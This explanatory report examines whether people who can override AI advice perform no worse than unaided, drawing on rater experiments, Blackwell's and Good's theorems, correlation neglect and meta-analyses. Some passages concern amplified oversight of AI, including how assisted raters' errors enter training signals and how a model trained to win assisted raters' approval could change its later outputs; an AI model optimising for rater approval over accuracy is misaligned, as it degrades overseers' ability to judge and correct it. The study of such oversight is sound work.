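# Whether being free to ignore AI advice keeps people from doing worse than they would alone

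## The claim, and what is compared with what

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system offers a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Doctors work this way with diagnostic software, lenders with credit-risk models, and judges with estimates of whether a defendant will reoffend. The person can override the system by giving a final answer that differs from its recommendation, and the European Union's AI Act counts this power among the means of human oversight. A person who distrusts the advice can ignore it and decide without it, so the advice seems unable to do harm.

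The claim is that a person free to ignore AI advice performs at least as well, on average, as the same person would without it in the same time. This report calls this the no-worse guarantee. The unaided baseline is the performance of the same or comparable people on the same cases, in the same time, without the advice.

### A rater and a sentence

For example, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took sentences that Google's Gemini had written in reply to users and paid online raters to judge whether each one was accurate. Some raters had only their own web research to go on. Others also saw output from an AI fact-checker, which had split the sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence and reached a verdict. Raters who saw the verdict also saw a warning that it could be wrong, and they could answer as they liked.

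Suppose a rater is checking a sentence that gives the year a bridge opened. Working alone, she searches, reads a page or two and decides. The assistant adds a verdict, which she can use or ignore, so she can still do everything she could do alone. It is a theorem that an idealised decision-maker, who weighs all information correctly and without time or effort, should not expect to do worse with this extra option.

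One of two mechanical rules, always following the AI or never following it, will always meet the guarantee that a rater does no worse than she would alone, but she has to know which rule suits the sentences in front of her. Across 1,918 sentences, individual raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%, so a rater who copied every verdict would have gained more than twelve percentage points. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, the AI was right only about 60% of the time, against 69.3% for raters working alone, so a rater would have done better to ignore every verdict.

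### Who relies on the claim

In their review of the psychology of AI-assisted decisions, *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) set a minimum expectation that people with AI help should do better than people without it, or at least no worse. They note that many studies met this standard mainly because the AI was more accurate than the participants, who could improve simply by following it every time. Such results reveal little about whether people can tell good advice from bad, and Steyvers and Kumar ask why, ethics and law aside, such a process should include a person at all.

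One reason to keep a person involved comes from amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people judge the work of AI systems that they could not judge well alone. It is more commonly called scalable oversight, but Jain and colleagues prefer the newer term because the older one can also mean covering a large number of outputs. Developers train models partly on human judgements, rewarding the outputs that people rate highly. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes raters who have AI assistants and raises the question of whether people tend to ignore such help or follow it uncritically. If a rater does worse with an assistant than without one, the extra mistakes go into the training signal, and the next model learns from them.

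How much of this happens today is unclear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. But human ratings are ordinary practice in training, and raters can consult a chatbot without a protocol.

### Three standards

The no-worse guarantee requires only that the assisted person do at least as well as they would alone. A stricter standard, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call human augmentation in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, requires the person to do better than they would alone. The strictest standard is complementarity, which the same paper calls synergy. It requires the person and the AI to do better together than either would alone.

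In the fact-checking study, raters scored 75.1% alone and the AI scored 87.7%, so an assisted rater who scores 80% beats the baseline and satisfies the guarantee but still does worse than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues' assisted raters also scored between the two figures when they rated the whole set. This pattern is common. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of human-AI experiments, pooled 1,955 effect sizes and found that people working with AI beat people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever was better, the person or the AI. The positive average does not establish the no-worse guarantee, because results varied widely between experiments and the average could be positive even if people did worse with AI in many of them.

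Meeting the complementarity standard can also make a result look better than it is. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, selected questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed people the model's two likeliest answers, each with an explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, against 37.7% for the model alone. That meets all three standards, the last by 0.6 of a point on fewer than 200 questions. But the gain came mostly from people adopting good suggestions, with accuracy rising by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right. Where they were wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, so there is little sign that people caught bad suggestions.

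Which standard matters depends on the alternative. A hospital choosing between software alone and software with a radiologist should care about complementarity. Someone overseeing an AI system often cannot fall back on the AI alone, because its trustworthiness is in doubt. The alternative is then the unaided person, so the modest standard is the one that matters. Readers also need to check what each paper means by "baseline". *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets its baseline at the better of the person alone and the AI alone, so a team can fall below that baseline and still do comfortably better than the unaided person.

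### What has to stay equal

Guo and colleagues describe a decision task by five elements: the truth that the payoff depends on, the process that generates the cases, the answers the person can give, the information the person sees, and the scoring rule. A fair test of the guarantee that people do no worse with AI advice than alone changes only the information. The people, the time and the stakes must also match between the two conditions, since a person with more to lose may try harder.

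People improve with practice, which makes it harder to match assisted and unaided groups. Jain and colleagues' unaided raters scored 75.1% in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, after the pool had practised. If the researchers had compared later assisted raters with the first unaided round, they would have credited the AI with the effect of practice, so they collected new baselines.

The number of people behind each answer also matters. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, scored panels of raters by the answer that most members gave. On one set of factual questions, leftover data from an earlier stage gave the unaided panels 7.26 responses per question, against about 3.15 for the assisted panels. Larger panels vote more accurately, so this inflated the unaided scores and reversed the apparent effect of assistance. A second error, on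 a different dataset, favored assistance. The software discarded answers in unexpected formats, which removed 25.8% of unaided responses but only 0.08% of those from one assisted group, and this produced most of that group's apparent advantage. Shi and colleagues found and corrected both errors, which few readers of a finished paper could have spotted.

The claim must account for time because advice takes time to read. If assisted raters get longer, the experiment measures the combined effect of the advice and the extra time. The guarantee compares performance in the same amount of time, so it is not met if an assisted rater needs twice as long to match her unaided accuracy. Shi and colleagues recorded substantial increases in completion time that did not consistently bring higher accuracy.

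Whether people do worse with advice than alone can also depend on how success is measured. Some of Shi and colleagues' raters judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with one form of help and 84.9% with another, while accuracy on safe plans rose. If passing an unsafe plan does far more harm than rejecting a safe one, the same answers could be no worse than unaided ones on average accuracy but worse when errors are weighted by harm. Scoring rules have subtler effects. Jain and colleagues counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, which is defensible, but under that rule a tool that only made raters less willing to abstain would raise their scores.

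### A guarantee on average

The claim is that, over many cases, the losses from advice do not exceed the gains. Advice can still make a particular answer worse. A rater may have the bridge's date right, see a wrong verdict from the AI and change her mind. This sometimes happens even to an ideal decision-maker, because good evidence can mislead in a single case.

"On average" therefore has to be defined over a particular set of tasks and people. The committees of Shi and colleagues did 0.8 points worse over the whole suite of 3,957 items when they could see the AI's candidate answers. They did more than 30 points better on questions about bias and fairness, but 26.3 points worse on a set of factual search questions. A different mix of tasks could have turned the overall loss into a gain. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that strong teams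 tended to neglect good advice and weak teams to accept bad advice. An average over all the teams could satisfy the guarantee even if some of them did worse with the AI than without it.

### Where the gains and losses come from

Every case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the advice is right and whether the person would have been right alone. The percentages below come from Shi and colleagues' unaided committees and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which answered the same items separately. The percentages for the two cells where person and AI were both right or both wrong are calculated by subtraction.

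| | Person alone right | Person alone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | 49.8%: the advice confirms a correct answer | 15.5%: a chance to gain; missing it is under-reliance |
| **Advice wrong** | 12.7%: a chance to lose; following the advice is over-reliance | 22.0%: following the advice leaves the answer wrong |

Over-reliance is following wrong advice in cases the person would have got right alone, so it can push her below her unaided baseline and violate the guarantee. Under-reliance is rejecting or neglecting correct advice in cases the person then gets wrong. If she would also have been wrong alone, she has wasted the advice but done no worse than she would have without it, however often this happens.

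Suppose the person changes her answer only when the AI contradicts it. Let s be the share of chances to gain that she takes, and m the share of chances to lose in which the advice misleads her. Per hundred cases, the change in her score is

15.5 × s − 12.7 × m.

She falls below the baseline when the second product exceeds the first, meaning she loses more cases to wrong advice than she gains from right advice. If she yields equally often to right and wrong advice, s equals m, and she gains whenever the AI is more accurate than she is. Here the AI's accuracy is 65.3% and the committees' is 62.5%, a difference of 2.8 points, which is also the difference between the two cells. With these figures, she does worse than the baseline if she yields to wrong advice more than about 1.22 times as often as to right advice. With an AI less accurate than she is, she would have to yield to wrong advice less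 often than to right advice just to match the baseline.

People sometimes change their answers in the remaining cells too. Wrong advice can prompt someone to look again and find the right answer, and right advice can confuse someone who was already right. It is therefore safer to compare total accuracy with and without the AI, separately for the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Shi and colleagues did this for raters who saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. Committee accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on items it got right. Weighted by how often Sonnet was wrong or right, that is about 5.6 cases lost and 4.8 gained per hundred, so overall accuracy fell from 62.5% to 61.7%. When Gemini instead split each question into parts and filled in those it was confident about, the losses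 were about 5.3 per hundred and the gains 7.3, and accuracy rose to 64.5%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the case for a causal interpretation is weaker. Shi and colleagues have no record that they assigned raters to conditions at random. They also sorted items by the answer the model gave on its own, which was not always the advice a rater saw. On two datasets, the model could search the web when working alone but not when assisting.

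Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of searching and checking for oneself. It is one cause of over-reliance and is easily confused with it. A rater can also follow a wrong verdict after careful thought, because the evidence for it looked good. And a rater who checks nothing does no harm on the sentences where the verdict is right.

Published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare because authors count different things. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as accepting incorrect advice, regardless of what the person would have answered alone. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are You Really Sure?* that this count includes people who were already wrong, and who therefore did no worse than they would have alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which a person abandons a correct initial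 answer for wrong advice. Measuring this requires asking for an answer before showing the advice, and when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. The denominators also differ. *AI, Take the Wheel* gives 1.7% for over-reliance and 3.9% for under-reliance, but the difference between these figures isn't meaningful, because the first is a share of initially correct answers and the second is a share of opportunities for help.

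Guo and colleagues object to counting errors this way. A team that does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone seems to have followed the AI too little, yet most of the mistakes counted may have come from accepting wrong advice. They propose measuring how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree, and comparing that rate with the rate of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They would measure separately the loss from siding with the AI in the wrong cases. If the ideal were to override the AI in a quarter of disagreements, a rater could override it at that rate and still choose the wrong quarter. With the shares in the table, that could leave her about four points below where she would have been alone.

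## Why ignoring advice protects an ideal decision-maker, and on what conditions

A strategy is a rule that gives an answer for everything a person might see. For the rater checking a bridge's opening date, an unaided strategy bases the answer on the pages she finds, and an assisted one can also use the AI's verdict. The argument that seeing the verdict cannot make her do worse has four steps.

1. Take any strategy she could follow alone.
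2. She can still follow it with the verdict on her screen, by giving the same answer whatever the verdict is.
3. Her score is then what it would have been alone, because neither her answers nor the truth has changed.
4. The strategies open to her with advice therefore include every unaided strategy, and the best of the larger set scores at least as well as the best of the smaller one.

The conclusion is about the best available strategy, so it applies to a real person only if she chooses that strategy, or one that does at least as well as she would have done alone. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) define the value of a signal as how much it would reduce a person's expected loss if she used it in the best possible way. This value is never negative, since she can always ignore the signal, but it is only an upper limit on the benefit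 she will actually get.

### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

The statistician David Blackwell stated the argument in general form. He used "experiment" to mean any source of observations whose probabilities depend on the truth, which covers a scan, a web search and an AI's verdict. A strategy has an expected loss in each state, or possible form of the truth, and its loss vector lists these losses. For example, a rater's loss vector might be a 20% error rate on accurate sentences and 30% on inaccurate ones.

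Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman in which experiment α is more informative than β if, for any set of available actions, every loss vector attainable with β is also attainable with α. The definition compares losses state by state, so it doesn't depend on how common inaccurate sentences are.

Blackwell linked this definition to a relation economists now call garbling. Experiment β is a garbling of α if someone could produce β's observations from α's by adding noise, without knowing the truth. A doctor with a sharp scan can do anything a doctor with a blurred copy can do, because she can blur her own. *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) reviews the classical results and gives the formal version of this argument, in which the better-informed person draws a fictitious observation with the right probabilities,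 then acts as the other person would have acted on it.

In 1951 Blackwell proved that α is more informative than β whenever β is a garbling of α, but he could prove the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein then settled the matter for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds the form that matters most for advice. If β is a garbling of α, every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with α, whatever her prior beliefs and whatever losses she attaches to errors. (A Bayesian holds probabilities and revises them by the rules of probability as evidence arrives.)

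The pages alone are a garbling of the pages plus the AI's verdict, because deleting the verdict leaves exactly what the rater would have seen without the AI. The pages and verdict together are therefore at least as informative as the pages alone, however bad the AI is.

The no-worse guarantee uses only this easy half of the theorem. The hard half concerns pairs of sources in which neither contains all the other's information. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short proof that if β is not a garbling of α, β is strictly better for some decision problem and some prior. A radiologist who has examined the patient and software that has processed a million scans each have information that the other lacks. Which does better alone therefore depends on the diagnosis and on how harmful each kind of error is. Blackwell's ordering does not rank the two against each other, but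 it does rank the radiologist with the software above the radiologist without it.

### Good's theorem

Blackwell compared sources of information. The statistician I. J. Good asked whether a particular person should always look at free evidence before she decides, and in a three-page note of 1967 he proved that she should. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let h stand for the possible truths, a for the answers she can give, and e for the advice she might receive. Let u(a, h) be the utility of answer a when h is true, and let P be her probabilities given everything she already knows about the case. Good's inequality is

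Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ Σₕ P(h | e) u(a, h) ≥ maxₐ Σₕ P(h) u(a, h).

On the left, she waits for the advice, revises her probabilities and picks the best answer in light of it, while on the right she picks one answer before seeing any advice.

The proof starts by moving P(e) inside the inner sum on the left. Since P(e) times P(h | e) is the joint probability P(h, e), the left side becomes Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ P(h, e) u(a, h). On the right, P(h) is the sum of P(h, e) over all e, which gives maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ P(h, e) u(a, h). Let a* be an answer that attains the maximum on the right. For each piece of advice e, the best answer for that e is worth at least as much as a*, and adding up over all e gives the inequality. The two sides are equal only if one answer is best whatever the advice is, so the advice could not have improved her decision.

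In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow apply the theorem to a tip on a horse race. A bet wins or loses one dollar. Suppose, for illustration, that a gambler thinks the horse wins 60% of the time when the tipster forecasts a win and 30% of the time when he forecasts a loss, and that he makes each forecast equally often. Without the tip, she thinks the horse has a 45% chance of winning and does not bet. With it, she bets only when he forecasts a win, and expects to make 20 cents per bet, or 10 cents per race.

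These probabilities are all her own. If the horse actually wins only 30% of the time after a favourable forecast, she loses 40 cents per bet on average, and free advice has made her poorer. Good's inequality still holds, because it is about the score she expects beforehand, while the no-worse guarantee is about the score she actually gets.

The logician Janina Hosiasson had separated the two claims in 1931, in a paper that Torsell reconstructs. Frank Ramsey had a similar result in an unpublished note, and L. J. Savage published one in 1954. Hosiasson considered a person who chooses among gambles many times. Her first argument shows that more evidence never lowers the person's expected total gain. Her second shows that it never lowers the person's actual gains, but this argument assumes that the person's probabilities equal the real frequencies of the events. With that assumption, Good's theorem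 becomes a version of the no-worse guarantee.

One objection to Good was that he had justified collecting new evidence but not using evidence already in hand. A rater whose screen shows the AI's verdict, whether she asked for it or not, already has such evidence. Good answered that consulting a record is an observation, so the same proof covers it as long as consulting the record requires almost no resources. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to evidence that shifts people's probabilities without making anything certain, as a vague or hesitant recommendation would.

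### Easy cases and hard cases

Suppose a person answers two-choice questions. Half are easy for her, and she gets 95% of them right. The other half are hard, and she gets 55% right, so alone she scores 75%. An AI is right 70% of the time on both kinds, and its errors are independent of hers.

If she keeps her own answer on the easy questions and takes the AI's on the hard ones, she scores the average of 95% and 70%, or 82.5%. No other strategy does better, because when she and the AI disagree, the AI is right about 66% of the time on hard questions and she is right about 89% of the time on easy ones. Following the AI on every question would correct her errors on 17.5% of questions and introduce new errors on 22.5%. Following it only on hard questions gives her 90% of those corrections and 37% of those new errors, for a net gain of 7.5 points over answering alone.

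Now suppose she believes the AI is nearly perfect. She follows it in every case, both where it corrects her mistakes and where it leads her into new ones, and scores 70%, five points below her unaided baseline. She was free to ignore the AI throughout, but given what she believed, following it was rational.

How wrong she can be about the AI's accuracy before it hurts her depends on how her estimate compares with her own accuracy. In each row of the table, the AI is actually right 70% of the time, and she makes the best choice given her estimate.

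| AI accuracy she believes in | What she does | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| 45% to 55% | Ignores the AI | 75% |
| 55% to 95% | Follows it on hard questions only | 82.5% |
| Above 95% | Follows it on all questions | 70% |

Someone who thinks the AI is right 90% of the time overestimates its accuracy by 20 percentage points but loses nothing, since she acts exactly as she would if she knew the truth. With moderate distrust, she misses the gain from the advice but stays at the baseline. Extreme distrust takes her below the baseline: if she thought the AI was right only 30% of the time, she would give the opposite answer on hard questions, expecting to do well, and would score 62.5%.

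The 7.5-point gain in the example also depends on her knowing which questions are hard. If she can't tell them from the easy ones, she can only compare her overall accuracy of 75% with the AI's 70%. She is right about 56% of the time when the two disagree, so her best strategy is to ignore the AI, and she gains nothing from its advice.

### What the argument assumes

Good's proof is valid, so whenever free evidence does harm, one of his premises must have failed. Such cases exist, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false as a general claim. For a person with an AI adviser, the premises amount to five conditions.

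- The unaided strategy stays available. She must still be able to give the answer she would have given alone. This fails if the software no longer offers that answer, or if seeing the advice alters the judgement she would have formed without it, as anchoring does.
- Ignoring the advice costs nothing. Ahmed and Salow count money, time and lost opportunities as costs, so even the seconds it takes to read a verdict matter when time is fixed.
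- Her beliefs about the adviser are right. She needs to know how often it is right, on which cases, and how its errors relate to her own.
- She aims at the outcome that the score measures.
- Nothing else changes. The advice may change her beliefs about the case, but not the case itself, and it must not change her effort, her stakes or the mix of cases she receives.

Together these conditions are enough for the guarantee, but not all of them are necessary. The person who thought the AI was 90% accurate broke one of them and still gained.

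The condition about aims is easy to overlook because Good's theorem is about utility, which can include anything the person cares about. A rater who earns a fixed sum per sentence may care about saving effort. In the example above, copying every answer from the AI lowers her accuracy by five points but saves her nearly all the work. She might choose to do that with perfectly accurate beliefs about the AI and be better off by her own standard. Good's theorem would hold for her, but the no-worse guarantee would fail for whoever relies on her ratings. Paying her for correct answers would bring her standard closer to theirs.

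The requirement that nothing else changes can fail gradually. If a developer trains a model to win the approval of assisted raters, next year's outputs will differ from those the model would have produced if the raters had been unaided. Comparing assisted and unaided raters on this year's outputs would measure the effect of advice on those outputs, but could miss its effect on later ones.

### Exceptions for other kinds of decision-maker

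Information can hurt the person who has it when other people react to her having it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) begins with games in which the player who moves first has an advantage, and the second player loses by seeing the first move. When two drivers race towards each other, one can force the other to swerve by throwing away her steering wheel, but only if he sees her do it. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that almost every game allows some small change in information that leaves a better-informed player worse off, unless one restricts in advance which features of the game may change.

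Learning more before hearing from an interested adviser can leave a person worse off, because the adviser may respond by revealing less. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) shows that this can happen when there are three or more states, three or more actions and at least two messages. An AI whose recommendation is fixed before the person investigates cannot respond in this way, but the people who design the AI or write the material it checks can still choose to reveal less.

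A person may also have reason to keep information from her future self. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, model someone who is tempted by a good that is pleasant now but may do harm later, and who cannot bind herself to a plan. She can find out for free how harmful it is, but she may stop before she knows, because learning that the harm is small would lead her later self to consume too much. In the model, all of her successive selves are better off when she chooses ignorance in this way than when she learns everything.

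People who do not maximise expected utility can also have reason to avoid free information. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that anyone who violates the independence condition will have reason to do so in some situation. The condition requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when both are mixed in the same way with a third.

*When Ignorance is Bliss* treats a case closer to AI advice. A person knows how often each outcome occurs but not how her observation relates to it. She therefore considers every probability distribution that fits what she knows and guards against the worst one. Ignoring the observation is then a sensible strategy. But this does not hold for every cautious rule. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) proves that, under certain limits on what is ambiguous, one worst-case rule keeps the Bayesian property that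 a more informative experiment is worth more.

A stranger exception concerns people who cannot tell exactly what evidence they have. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings. A glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring possibilities. If it points to 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. Whatever the position, a glance makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" look twice as likely as the right one. Someone offered a bet on either answer that costs 60 cents and returns a dollar if correct will decline before looking and buy a losing bet afterwards. Philosophers dispute whether evidence can work like this, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that it isn't obviously impossible.

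### Counting the same evidence twice

For a doctor or rater with a recommendation on the screen, wrong beliefs about the adviser are a more common danger than most of these exceptions. Those beliefs can be wrong even when the person knows exactly how accurate the AI is. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who do not. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%. After two, it is 83.1% if the doctor and the AI used separate evidence. But if the AI only reprocessed the scan the doctor had already read, and so flags exactly the same patients, the second flag adds nothing. The probability is still 6.5%, and a doctor who treats the AI's flag as independent confirmation will be far too sure that the patient has the disease.

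This mistake is called correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues cite experiments in which people make it, including work with radiologists, and build a model to find out when it makes assistance harmful. They start with an identity that holds for squared error and a family of similar losses:

improvement over working alone = value of the advice if used perfectly − penalty for using it imperfectly.

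The value term cannot be negative, so assistance makes decisions worse exactly when the penalty is larger than the value term. To calculate the two terms, the model assumes that a person estimates an unknown number and that her loss is the square of her error. There are many separate, equally reliable clues to the number. The person sees some of them and averages them, while the AI outputs the average of the clues it has. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already had.

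Amin and colleagues measure the strength of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. Let p₀ be the precision of what the person knew before looking at the case, p_H the precision of her own clues and p_A that of the AI's. Alone, her expected loss is 1/(p₀ + p_H). With the AI's estimate, and with the mistaken belief that its clues are all new to her, her expected loss is

1/T + 2λp_A/T², where T = p₀ + p_H + p_A.

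The 1/T is what she thinks her loss is. The other term is the price of the overlap.

Suppose a doctor has eight clues and an AI has four, three of which the doctor also has, so λ is 0.75. If precisions are scaled so that her clues together count 1, her background knowledge counts 1, and the AI's clues together count 0.5, her expected loss alone is 0.50. With the AI's estimate, she believes her expected loss has fallen to 0.40, but it has risen to 0.52. An ideal decision-maker who knew the overlap would have used the same estimate to reduce it to 0.489. The advice could therefore have lowered her expected loss by 0.011, but her misuse of it left that loss 0.031 above the ideal.

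The ideal gain is small partly because the AI reports only an average. If it had instead given the doctor its one new clue, her loss would have been about 0.471. Amin and colleagues similarly recommend that interfaces separate what is new in the AI's information from what the person already has.

In this model, assistance lowers the quality of decisions when p_A is less than (p₀ + p_H)(2λ − 1). If the person already has less than half of the AI's information, the right side is negative and assistance always helps, even though she still counts some evidence twice. With more overlap, a weak AI does harm and a strong one may help. At an overlap of 0.75, if the doctor and the AI each have eight clues, two of the AI's clues are new to her, but its help makes her decisions neither better nor worse.

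A new version of the AI does not necessarily overlap less with what its users know. Amin and colleagues show that if the AI draws its clues at random from a fixed pool, the share of those clues that the person already knows stays about the same as the AI collects more. They therefore treat overlap as a feature of the field of work, separate from the AI's strength. New kinds of data or a change in how people work could alter the overlap.

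In the model, neglecting correlation is enough to make the doctor do worse with help than alone, even though she is right about her own accuracy and the AI's and is aiming at the measured outcome. The model doesn't establish how often real people are in her position. The formulas depend on normally distributed clues and squared error, and Amin and colleagues leave the measurement of overlap in actual fields to later work. People who neglect correlation also may not weigh everything else as well as this doctor does.

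### Why no fixed rule is safe

The doctor was wrong about how the AI's evidence related to hers. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) ask what can be guaranteed when nobody knows how the agents' evidence is related. In their setting, two or more agents, such as a person and an AI, answer a set of yes-or-no questions. Each agent gives a calibrated probability that the answer is yes, which means, for example, that the answer is yes in exactly 70% of the cases to which it gives 70%. An agent working alone answers yes when its probability is above 50% and no when it is below.

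A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that takes these probabilities and returns yes or no, for example by averaging them or siding with the more confident agent. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, in every setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent. They call it non-collaborative if it always gives the answer of one particular agent, except possibly when some agent is completely certain. When the chosen agent's probability is exactly 50%, the rule must always give the same answer. They prove that every reliable rule is non-collaborative.

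Any rule that really combines a person's judgements with an AI's will, in some setting, do worse than either would alone. The proof constructs such a setting for each rule. For the rule of siding with the more confident agent, the construction can start from nine cases.

| Cases | Truth | Person's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 67% | 25% | AI's no, wrong |
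| 1 | No | 67% | 0% | AI's no, right |
| 6 | No | 0% | 25% | Person's no, right |

Both agents are calibrated. The person gives three cases a 67% chance of being yes, and two of them are. The AI gives eight cases a 25% chance of being yes, and two of them are. Alone, the person gets eight of the nine cases right and the AI gets seven. The rule also gets seven, because it uses the AI's answer in the two cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong.

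In nine more cases, the two roles are swapped. The person gets seven of these right, the AI eight and the rule seven. Over all eighteen cases, the person and the AI each get 15 right, while the rule gets only 14.

The general proof follows the same plan. If the rule does not always follow a given agent, some combination of probabilities makes it give the opposite answer to that agent's. Peng and colleagues build a setting around that combination in which the rule is wrong, the agent it overruled does strictly better, and no other agent does worse than the rule. They do this for each agent and mix the settings in equal parts, so that in the mixture the rule does worse than every agent.

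The no-worse guarantee compares the rule only with the person, so a single step of this proof covers it. If a rule ever replaces the person's answer with a different one when the AI is less than certain and she is not at exactly 50%, then in some setting the rule does worse than she would alone. Letting the AI decide when she is at exactly 50% is also risky, because a calibrated AI can be wrong more often than right on the cases that leave her undecided.

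In the one scheme that still works, one agent makes all the decisions and another steps in only when it is completely certain, which amounts to correcting obvious errors. Peng and colleagues compare this to automated line calls in tennis and offside calls in soccer, where the human referee decides everything else. When a calibrated agent gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, it is never wrong, whatever the other agent believes. A probability of 95% is not enough, because the agent is right in 95% of all the cases where it gives that figure but may be right much less often in those where the other agent disagrees. Few real systems could meet this strict standard of certainty, so in practice the scheme depends on someone having checked how accurate the AI is in the cases where it would step in.

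These results are compatible with Blackwell's theorem that more information never hurts, because his theorem assumes that the person can choose her strategy to suit the setting. In every setting, some strategy that uses the advice does at least as well as working alone, and a person who knows the setting can find it. Peng and colleagues fix the strategy before the setting is known and require it to work in every setting. The eighteen cases are consistent with both theorems. Someone who knew how the probabilities fit together would notice that the answer is yes whenever one agent gives 67% and the other 25%, and no otherwise. She would get all eighteen right, while the more-confident rule gets fourteen right from the same numbers.

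The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that combining judgements often fails. It covers only yes-or-no questions scored as right or wrong, and rules that involve no chance. When the agents give probabilities scored by squared error, averaging them never does worse than the less accurate of the two, though it can do worse than the person alone if the AI is poor.

Methods that succeed use information that the theorem assumes is unavailable. In the example with easy and hard questions, this was the fact that the AI's errors were independent of the person's. Peng and colleagues conclude that where independence cannot be assumed, someone has to learn how the person's and the AI's answers are related, using data on both sets of answers and the correct ones. To decide when to override the AI, a person needs to know how often it has been right in similar cases when the two of them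 disagreed, because knowing its overall accuracy is not enough.

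## What experiments comparing assisted and unaided people have found

The theorems describe an ideal decision-maker. The broadest evidence on real people comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. Of the 5,126 papers the search found, 74 qualified, and they provided 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so nearly all the evidence concerns people who could override the AI.

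People with AI scored on average 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), so the average gain is almost certainly positive. But they scored on average 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone in the experiment, the person or the AI.

Results from individual experiments vary far more than that interval suggests. Sampling error explains only about 6% of the variation, and the rest comes from differences between the experiments. If the true effects followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.6, about one in seven would be negative, meaning that people did worse with AI than alone. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool needs to know whether this would happen to its own staff.

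Published experiments may also make AI assistance look more helpful than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues found that less precise experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, as would happen if small experiments with disappointing results often went unpublished. They found no such pattern when assisted people were compared with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They suggest that this is because researchers and journals care mostly about whether people improve. They did not adjust the average gain for this possible bias.

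### Gains from copying a better adviser

Steyvers and Kumar point out that people can improve simply by copying an AI that is more accurate than they are. One experiment in the meta-analysis, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows why this matters. It used equally accurate AI advice for several tasks, some much harder for people than others.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
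| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Participants in both experiments did no worse with the AI than alone, but with the hotel reviews it would have been hard to do worse. They gained 14 points, and would have gained 18 by copying every AI answer. With the birds, they gained 9 points, although copying would have lowered their scores by 8. If their errors were independent of the AI's, the AI was right and they were wrong on about 14% of the images, so to gain 9 points they must have corrected their answers on at least 65% of those images. Some participants also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of image.

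The pooled results show the same contrast. People with AI beat people alone by 0.74 standard deviations where the AI was better than the person, and by 0.46 (interval 0.28 to 0.66) where the person was better. The smaller figure is better evidence that being free to ignore advice keeps people from doing worse than they would alone, because in those experiments copying the AI would have lowered their scores. It may be an underestimate, because an unaided group that scores well by luck is more likely to be classed as better than the AI, and its inflated score makes the gain from assistance look smaller.

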